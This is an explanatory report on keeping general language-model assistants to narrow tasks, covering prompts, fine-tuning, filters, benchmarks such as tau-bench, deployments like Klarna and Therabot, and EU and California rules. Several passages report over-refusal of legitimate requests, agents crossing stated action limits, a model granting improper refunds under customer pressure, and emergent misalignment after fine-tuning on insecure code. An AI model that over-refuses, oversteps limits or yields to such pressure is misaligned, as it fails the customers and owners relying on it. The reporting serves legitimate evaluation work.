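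Two simple additions to the prompt helped some models. One was a reminder, after each user message, to return to the original instructions. The other was an instruction to restate the request in its shortest form and then decide whether to answer. The reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 per cent, and the model still accepted 98 per cent of in-scope questions. But the same reminder reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions from 97 to 57 per cent, and Mistral's in Hindi from 67 to 19 per cent.

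Longer instructions had a similar drawback. When Lei and colleagues extended them from one paragraph to eight, Mistral refused 77 per cent of disguised questions, up from 7, but accepted only 72 per cent of in-scope questions, down from 91. An owner who copies a prompt that worked on another model therefore needs to test it again, with in-scope requests as well as out-of-scope ones.

### Requests that are partly allowed

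Some requests are only partly within an assistant's task. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask a food company's assistant which lunch to choose. The assistant may describe the products but must not give personal medical advice, so it should answer only part of the question.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on such cases, using rules for 30 invented companies. The five models compared made mistakes on 2.4 to 4.2 per cent of requests involving one rule, but on 16 to 49 per cent of those involving several, where GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate. When the assistant made a mistake, it usually either gave the permitted information along with something forbidden, or withheld both.

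Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures, and a language model marked the answers, so these aren't error rates for ordinary use. But when people labelled 1,000 cases from working chatbots, 47.6 per cent involved more than one rule, so the problem is common. A test like OffTopicEval, in which every question is either allowed or forbidden, will miss this kind of mistake.

### Training a model to stay on the subject

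Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train models to stay on task. They had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as health, travel and banking, and then add remarks that led away from the task. The assistant in the conversations responded to each of these remarks with a polite refusal.

Digressions were harder to catch when they stayed close to the original subject. After booking a flight to Miami, a customer might ask for a book recommendation, which is plainly a new subject, or for the best beaches near Miami, which sounds like a natural next question. A travel company might want its assistant to answer the second. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 53 per cent of the 100 digressions that two experts wrote for banking conversations, compared with 74 per cent of those that a language model wrote.

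NVIDIA's own model caught 10 per cent of the experts' digressions before the extra training. Afterwards it caught 75 or 95 per cent, depending on which language model had written the training conversations. The version that caught 95 per cent also rejected 3.3 per cent of legitimate messages, compared with 0.5 per cent for the other. The test was small and covered only banking, but the training had excluded banking, so the models had learned something more general than a list of forbidden subjects.

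Lei and colleagues had much less success. They fine-tuned two models on 2,000 separate questions, half of them out of scope, and one model's refusal rate on plain out-of-scope questions fell from 60 per cent to 3 per cent. Sreedhar and colleagues had used digressions inside whole conversations, which may explain the difference, though the models and other details differed too. Fine-tuning can clearly help keep a model to its task, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse out-of-scope questions.

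Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour far from that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The same training didn't have this effect when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the insecure code alone was not the cause.

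*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting changes as broad but uneven across questions, so a developer who tests only a few questions could easily miss them.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model even on harmless material, such as medical questions or general instructions, can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. The owner of an assistant fine-tuned for one job therefore has to test how it responds to requests well outside that job.

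### Filters and limits on actions

A separate filter leaves the main model unchanged. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua and Chan (2024) trained filters at Singapore's government technology agency to judge whether a message was relevant to an assistant's instructions. They criticized existing filters for blocking too many legitimate requests.

Filtering out off-topic questions remains difficult. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built a filter for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about cash management. They trained a small language model on 250 real questions and 250 invented off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real questions. It classified 76 per cent correctly, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.2 with written instructions. A filter that accepted every question would have scored 77 per cent, because 154 of the 200 were in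 scope.

For this reason Lakara and colleagues also report macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each class. The small model scored 0.66, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, and accepting everything would score about 0.44, so the small model was better than the alternatives at telling off-topic questions from legitimate ones. Together, its two figures imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and blocked about 24 of the 154 legitimate ones, or roughly one in six.

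Limits on the actions of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) hold firmly when ordinary software enforces them, but written limits are only instructions, which the agent may not follow. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 web tasks, with and without a stated boundary. Depending on the model, the agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs. More capable agents did not reliably keep to their limits better.

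An airline can't disconnect the refund system if its assistant has to issue small refunds. The software can check the amount of each refund, but it can't easily check whether the customer deserves it, so part of the decision still depends on the model's judgement.

### Whether a narrow skill can be had on its own

All these methods, except using a smaller model, start with a broadly capable model and are meant to keep most of its abilities out of use. It would be simpler to build a model with only the abilities the job needs. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied two obstacles to this in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

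The first is that a narrow skill may depend on simpler skills that training on the narrow task alone doesn't teach. In their main experiment, a network had to say whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. Each simple task covered one group of four positions, and the combined task covered four such groups together, 16 positions in all.

The groups 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1110 contain three, two, one and three ones, so they are odd, even, odd and odd. Because three of the groups are odd, the total number of ones, nine, is also odd. A network that can already classify each group as odd or even only has to combine four answers. A network that starts with the combined task has to find a pattern across 16 positions, and getting part of the pattern right gives it almost no information about the rest.

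Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple and combined tasks together, and 27 learned the combined one. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined task alone learned it, even after two billion examples. They describe the task as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The result shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but not how often it is. Customer service looks like a plausible case, since customers' messages often draw on everyday knowledge well beyond the company's business.

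The second obstacle is that skills in a broadly trained network can share artificial neurons, the small units that make up the network, so engineers can't always remove unwanted skills cleanly by deleting neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one family. A little retraining often brought back part of the other, because the same neurons had served both. The amount of overlap varied with the network's random starting point.

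Removing the unwanted skill worked better when the network was first trained further on the task to be kept, with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero. In the small networks, this removed the skill so thoroughly that retraining no longer restored it.

Researchers cut down a language model with about a billion parameters while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. Cutting the model down and retraining it took less data than training a new small model. But after retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model had no separate set of Python neurons to preserve, or at least none that their method could find. The researchers didn't check whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, so the experiment shows how to make a model smaller, but not that it becomes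 narrow.

### Small models for repetitive work

A company may not need to remove a general model's other skills if a small model is cheap and does the task well enough. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that many of the requests agents send to large general models are comparatively simple, and propose sending these to small models instead. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

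NVIDIA publishes small language models and sells the chips that companies use to train and run them, so it would benefit if the idea caught on. It also profits from large models, so its interest is not entirely one-sided. The argument is convincing for a step such as turning "Tuesday, before noon" into a flight search, where software can check the format and the company has thousands of past examples. It is weaker for the customer's first message, which could be about anything.

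A small model can still be general, because developers usually train it on broad text too, so it also needs to be confined to its task. Size is a poor guide to how well a model keeps to that task. In tests by Lei and colleagues, a Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters refused only 19 per cent of plain out-of-scope questions and 1 per cent of disguised ones. A version with 8 billion parameters refused 46 per cent of the disguised questions, more than the version with 235 billion.

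### Refusing too much and answering too much

Any assistant can avoid out-of-scope answers by refusing everything, so excessive refusal can look like progress if developers report only one kind of error. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful political requests. Its rate of unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26 to 0.1 per cent, but its rate of wrongful refusals on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 2 to 74 per cent.

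For an owner, the balance depends heavily on what customers ask. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 950 are in scope, 40 are plainly out of scope and 10 are disguised. The rates that Lei and colleagues measured would give these results:

| Assistant | Good requests refused | Out-of-scope requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instructions only | 32 | 7 |
| The same, restating each request first | 172 | 3 |
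| The same, with a reminder of its instructions | 413 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, instructions only | 2 | 2 |

The reminder prevents about six out-of-scope answers but turns away 381 more customers with valid requests. If each wrongful refusal costs £1 of an employee's time, the reminder is worthwhile only if an out-of-scope answer costs more than about £62 on average. An answer about astronomy won't cost that much, though an unauthorised promise or a wrong medicine dose might.

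Lei and colleagues give acceptance and refusal equal weight in a single score. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored highest among the open models in their main comparison, though it refused more than a quarter of the in-scope questions. Few companies would want that model on a phone line where almost every caller has a legitimate request.

Some filters let the owner choose the balance between the two kinds of error. *Lattice* (2026) describes a filter for harmful content that wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless conversations, and defends that setting for uses where missing harmful content is worse. But changing the setting often just trades one kind of error for the other. In the example, Claude Opus 4.1 makes fewer wrongful refusals than all three versions of Flash-Lite and gives fewer out-of-scope answers than two of them, so an owner who dislikes every available setting may do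 better to change the model.

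## What restricted assistants built on general models have delivered

An airline assistant that handles only flights and baggage can still cancel the wrong booking. Researchers have measured how often such assistants complete their tasks correctly, mostly by testing them on simulated customers. There is less evidence from real customers and patients, and much of it comes from companies that sell or run the assistants.

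### Simulated customers

The best-known test is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service assistants. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following private instructions about what to ask for. The assistant gets a rule book and tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and orders. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the rules forbid, so the assistant has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

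When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the only final state that the rules and the customer's wishes allow. It also checks that the assistant told the customer any necessary facts, such as the refund amount. An assistant that returns the wrong item fails, however pleasant the conversation was. But an assistant can pass after breaking a rule if the violation doesn't change the final database, for example if it returns an item without asking the customer to confirm.

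The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues read 36 of its failures in the shop. In just over half, it entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter it misapplied the rules, and in most of the rest it did only part of the job. For example, one customer wanted a wrong address corrected on all her orders, but the assistant stopped after checking one order.

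### Succeeding every time

A company also wants its assistant to treat the same request the same way each time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every task and its attempts are independent, then:

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An assistant that looks 90 per cent reliable would therefore get through eight attempts without a failure only 43 per cent of the time.

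To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if three of four attempts succeed, both attempts succeed in three of the six pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.5.

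GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but a little under 25 per cent on all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent (0.61⁸), so the model must have succeeded at some tasks nearly every time and at others hardly ever. This split is useful to an owner who can tell the two groups apart, because the assistant can handle the first and pass the second to staff.

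The single-attempt score is a better guide than pass^8 to the share of customers who get good service, because each customer needs only one success.

### Newer scores

Sierra has extended the test twice. The latest version, which systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* dates to March 2026, adds spoken conversations and a bank whose rules are scattered across 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* gives these approximate success rates on a single attempt:

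| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks by text, model reasons before replying | 85% |
| The same by text, without such reasoning | 54% |
| The same by voice, on a clear line | 31–51% |
| The same by voice, with noise, accents and interruptions | 26–38% |
| Banking by text, GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Banking by text, with the right documents supplied | 40% |

In a later post that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra put the best banking score at roughly 37 per cent. Newer models may well have passed that.

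The voice assistants often failed because they misheard one letter of a name or confirmation code and so couldn't verify the caller, a problem familiar to designers of older telephone systems.

The low scores in banking can't come from the range of topics, because banking is no broader a subject than air travel. To resolve a disputed payment, the assistant may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in the documents. Even when given the right documents, the model failed 60 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that searching was only part of the problem. Anyone choosing an easy job for an assistant should consider the number of dependent steps as well as the subject.

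### Faults in the tests

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read records of the conversations and found errors in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks. In nine tasks the expected answer contradicted the rule book, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was at fault. Without those 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The models must have averaged under 2 per cent on the faulty tasks, which therefore measured practically nothing.

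Their search began with tasks that nearly every model failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The corrected figure could therefore be somewhat too high.

Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks, but checking hasn't caught every error. For the second version, described in *τ²-Bench* (2025), reviewers ran a simulation of every task and refined the instructions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) still found an error in a task where a customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other flights cost. The assistant correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but it failed the task because the answer key listed $1,628, which included reservations she had asked to cancel.

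A good score can also hide a weakness. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pressing for something the rules forbid. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A filter for off-topic messages wouldn't prevent this, because a customer demanding a refund is on topic. Real customers would presumably learn which arguments work and share them.

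### Suggestions for support staff

The best field study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered customers' technical questions for a large American software company. During late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3, which the tool's makers had fine-tuned on the company's past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The tool read each chat and suggested replies only to the agent, who could use, edit or ignore them.

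Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour, or 0.30 more on a base of about two. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, and agents who had the tool and two months of experience performed as well as those who had more than six months of experience but no tool. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Customer satisfaction didn't change noticeably.

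Managers decided who got the tool first, so this was not a randomised experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's results before and after getting the tool with those of agents who didn't have it at the time. They found similar results in a small pilot group that the company had picked at random. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

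GPT-3 was weak by later standards but still useful, because a person read everything it wrote before the customer did. The tool also gave no suggestions on subjects where it had too little training data. The study is strong evidence for that arrangement, but it does not show what would have happened if the company had let the model answer customers alone.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let a model answer customers alone. The company announced in early 2024 that the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as much as human agents did, cut repeat enquiries by 25 per cent and resolved problems in under 2 minutes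 instead of 11. The company expected a financial benefit of $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

All of these figures are Klarna's own, and they are hard to reconcile. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take people about 420,000 hours a month, but 700 full-time agents work only about 112,000. The figures agree only if agents usually handled nearly four chats at once, if much of the 11 minutes was waiting, or if the assistant got the short, easy questions. The last explanation is quite likely, and it would make it unfair to compare the staff's 11 minutes with the assistant's 2.

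In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered quality, as Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки* reports. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. The company started hiring again, beginning with a pilot of two remote agents. An analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive (2025) said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna maintains that satisfaction never fell.

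Klarna kept the assistant. In November 2025 the company said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, and Fortune (2026) repeated a claim of 800 agents the following February. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, from July 2026, describes Klarna as recruiting staff for the harder cases.

The company's accounts give a rough check on its claim of large savings. Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, but the number of active users grew by 32 per cent, so the cost per user fell by about 10 per cent. That fall is consistent with a real saving from the assistant, though a growing company often spends less per customer anyway.

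Klarna's own account of its change of course suggests that the assistant was good enough for most enquiries, but that the company had cut too many of the staff who dealt with the rest. This explanation fits the account better than the one sometimes given, that the chatbot failed.

### Therabot

In March 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on language models to give therapy for depression, anxiety and eating problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports that making it took more than 100,000 hours and involved over 70 specialists.

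The trial assigned 106 adults to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, and the benefits were still present four weeks after treatment ended. The 51 per cent improvement in depression often cited in news reports compares Therabot's users with their own earlier scores, so it doesn't account for the smaller improvement among people on the waiting list.

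Like the 2021 Woebot trial, the Therabot trial used a waiting list as its comparison, which is weak and can't show whether Therabot's specialised training mattered. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials with an active comparison, and notes that participants in the eating-disorder group were at high risk but had no established disorder.

Staff supervised the conversations throughout. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as signs of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. Heinz and colleagues therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and their results may not apply if a health service drops the supervisors to save money.

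### Wrong answers on the right subject

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's reply linked to the page containing the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

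Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

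Writers often cite the Air Canada chatbot case as a failure of generative AI, but the airline never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was widely known. A scripted bot with an outdated sentence could have made the same mistake. Either way, the chatbot was meant to answer questions of this kind.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. The chatbot used a language model and was built on Microsoft's technology. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it was telling users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot running and added stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani,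 called it unusable and said he would shut it down to save money.

The MyCity chatbot stayed on its subject when it gave these answers. Restricting a chatbot to business rules leaves an owner with fewer things to check, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are correct. The restriction may even have made matters worse, because a chatbot on an official website that talks only about city rules looks like an authority on them. A restaurant owner who has to ask whether she can take a share of the tips is unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

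### Specialised and general assistants compared

Few studies compare a specialised assistant with an unrestricted one used for the same purpose. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) did so with 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, an app that uses a language model to lead people through structured therapy sessions. Another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third had no chatbot. Both chatbot groups were meant to have nine conversations in three weeks.

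On the main depression questionnaire, both chatbots did better than no intervention by nearly the same amount, 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety or general well-being, and they did not differ significantly on any measure. Only 39 per cent of users of ChatMind, the specialised app, completed all their sessions, compared with 62 per cent of ChatGPT users. ChatMind's sessions could last half an hour, while the ChatGPT group had to talk for only ten minutes, which may explain some of the gap.

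The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either system. It also couldn't test the main argument for a specialised app in this field, safety in a crisis, because no emergencies arose in either group. ChatMind sent people who mentioned suicide to national helplines, while the researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards. For people with mild problems, though, the specialised design had no measurable benefit.

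*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) made nearly the opposite comparison, keeping the job the same and changing the technology. The researchers gave 81 people a version of Woebot with a language model and 79 people the usual scripted version. After two weeks, the two groups were about equally satisfied and felt equally close to the program. But users confirmed that the language model had understood their problem 98 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the script.

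Filters checked all the model's inputs and outputs, and reviewers found no breach of the main safety rules in 2,207 generated replies. The oddest reply cheerfully mentioned having a good time and making memories to a user who had said only that they felt hungover. All the researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and they didn't measure whether anyone's health improved more with the model. Still, the study measured fairly cleanly what a model's breadth adds to a restricted program, which was better understanding but not greater satisfaction.

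### Gains from the restriction and gains from the model

Yao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the restriction itself. They took the rule book away from two assistants and left them the same tools and tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Model | Tasks | Without rule book | With rule book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Shop | 56.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | Airline | 10.8% | 33.2% |
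| GPT-3.5 | Shop | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Airline | 9.6% | 10.8% |

In the shop, whose rules are mostly common sense, GPT-4o scored almost as well without them because it had already learned from its general training how returns and exchanges usually work. The airline's rules on baggage and cancellation are much more arbitrary, and there adding the rule book tripled GPT-4o's score. The same rule book barely improved GPT-3.5's score, apparently because the model couldn't follow rules that complicated. The value of the airline's instructions therefore depended on how broad and skilled the model was, so it makes little sense to credit the whole gain to either the instructions or the model.

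A rule book also combines information the assistant couldn't otherwise know, such as how many free bags a gold member gets, with prohibitions, such as a ban on changing a basic economy ticket. The support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied got its specialised knowledge from the company's own chats. Such information plainly can make an assistant better at its job. Banning unrelated subjects, such as astronomy, may save an airline some money and embarrassment, but none of these studies compared the same assistant with and without such a ban, so they give no reason to think that it makes answers about baggage more accurate.

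## How policy uses the distinction, and whether it should favour narrow systems

Lawmakers and platform owners separate narrow systems from general ones to decide, for example, who must document a model or who may use a messaging service. Their rules can depend on how developers trained a system, what it can do, or what people use it for. A help desk built on a general model may therefore count as narrow under one rule and general under another. Some writers want governments to favour narrow systems over general ones.

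### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates models separately from the products that companies build on them. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models that developers are still using only for research or prototyping.

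This is a test of competence, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission added a rough test based on the amount of computation used in training. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above the threshold probably counts as general-purpose if it can also generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

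Engineers usually estimate the computing needed to train a language model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable values in the network) by the pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion pieces of text:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is a little below the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes another model, with only 1 billion parameters, that used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the threshold, because its developers trained it for 370,000 hours of chip time. A small model can therefore qualify while a larger one doesn't. Both models would have exceeded the 10²² FLOP threshold in the Commission's earlier working paper, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares with the final text.

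The law firm Freshfields points out that the threshold is only indicative. A model above it is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech or sharpens images, and a model below it may qualify if it is broad enough. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) lists weather modelling as another task too narrow to count, and criticises the continued lack of a definition for "significant generality".

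A model trained only on legal texts would be harder to classify than these examples, because it might draft contracts, summarise judgments, translate statutes and answer questions, all within one field. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines aren't binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from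 attack, and report serious incidents.

The model inside an airline's help desk remains general-purpose under the EU AI Act, however strict the airline's instructions are, but most of the duties fall on the company that made the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the maker remains responsible for those duties unless it has explicitly ruled out distribution in the EU.

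Fine-tuning could also make the airline a model provider, but only if it used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens from old customer chats would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth as much, so an ordinary company will not come close to the one-third threshold.

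The supplier of the help desk, which may be the airline or a contractor, has a simpler duty. Since August 2026 it has had to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. That duty applies to any AI system that talks to people, narrow or general.

### A "narrow procedural task"

The Act also uses "narrow" in its rules for high-risk systems, where it describes a task rather than a model. An annex lists sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk, which gives its provider much heavier duties.

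Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The Act's preamble gives the examples of sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications. The exception also covers systems that improve work a person has already done, check for departures from past decisions, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. It never covers a system that profiles people.

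This test is based on intended use. Suppose a benefits office builds an assistant on the same general model as the airline's. If the assistant sorts letters into housing claims and disability claims, it probably qualifies for the exception. If it recommends which applicants should get housing benefit, it almost certainly doesn't, even though it handles only one subject. Whether the task is procedural matters more here than whether it is narrow, since a single task can change someone's life.

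Airline customer service isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so the help desk doesn't need the exception. The high-risk duties don't apply yet either, because an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act thus regulates models according to what they can do and products according to what they are for. This division is sensible because the model's maker can't know every way customers will use the model, and the airline can't inspect how the maker trained it.

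### Companion chatbots in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like, adaptive responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, its operator must tell them it isn't one. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Children get further protections, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

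California's definition is based on competence, and almost any open chatbot built on a large language model would meet it. A similar law that New York passed earlier in 2025 refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and start conversations. California's does not, so it covers slightly more systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Crowell & Moring warns in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that California's law may also cover website assistants with harmless purposes.

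The legislature then excluded some systems, using a different test for each:

- A bot is exempt if people use it only for customer service, business operations, technical help, internal research or certain kinds of productivity work. This is a test of use.
- A video game character is exempt if its replies are limited to the game and it *cannot* discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated topics. This sounds like a test of competence.
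- A stand-alone voice-controlled speaker is exempt if it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to produce replies that stir a user's emotions. This is a test of behaviour.

An airline help desk is exempt under the first test, although the model inside it could easily act as a companion. But the legislature didn't specify whose use matters. If a customer talks to the help desk every evening about his divorce, he is using it as a companion, even though the airline offers it only for customer service. The airline's intention probably determines whether the exemption applies, because otherwise any user could change a product's legal category by misusing it.

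The word "cannot" in the video game exemption is harder to apply. A blacksmith in a fantasy game plainly can't discuss self-harm if a writer scripted its lines. A blacksmith built on a general model may have instructions not to, but Lei and colleagues found that some models with such instructions answered most disguised questions on forbidden subjects. A strict court could decide that the second blacksmith can discuss self-harm despite the company's instructions. A game studio would then need filters or training that hold up under testing, which seems a reasonable requirement for an exemption from rules meant to protect children.

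A product limited to one job can also count as a companion. A French tutoring chatbot, for example, might play a friendly café owner and remember what the learner did last weekend. It teaches only French, but teaching isn't clearly among the exempt uses. If a chatbot isn't exempt, its purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* notes.

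### General assistants on WhatsApp

Private companies also distinguish between narrow and general systems. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, lets businesses connect their own systems to the service to message customers. It designed the connection for customer service, but AI companies began using it to offer their assistants. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*).

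In October 2025 Meta barred AI providers from its WhatsApp connection when AI is "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer, and Meta alone decides what that means, according to the terms published by 9to5Mac. SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta's new policy* (2025) reports that the ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. A travel company could still use a booking bot for customer support, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*.

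The October wording tested how a model was used. The same OpenAI model could talk to WhatsApp users as an airline's help desk but not as ChatGPT. The test didn't strictly measure breadth, however. A company selling a bot that only teaches algebra would also have had trouble with it, because the AI is the product.

The ban left Meta AI as the only general assistant on WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 4 December. Meta changed its policy on 4 March 2026 to readmit rivals for a fee, but the Commission provisionally concluded that the fee had the same effect as a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029,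 whichever comes first.

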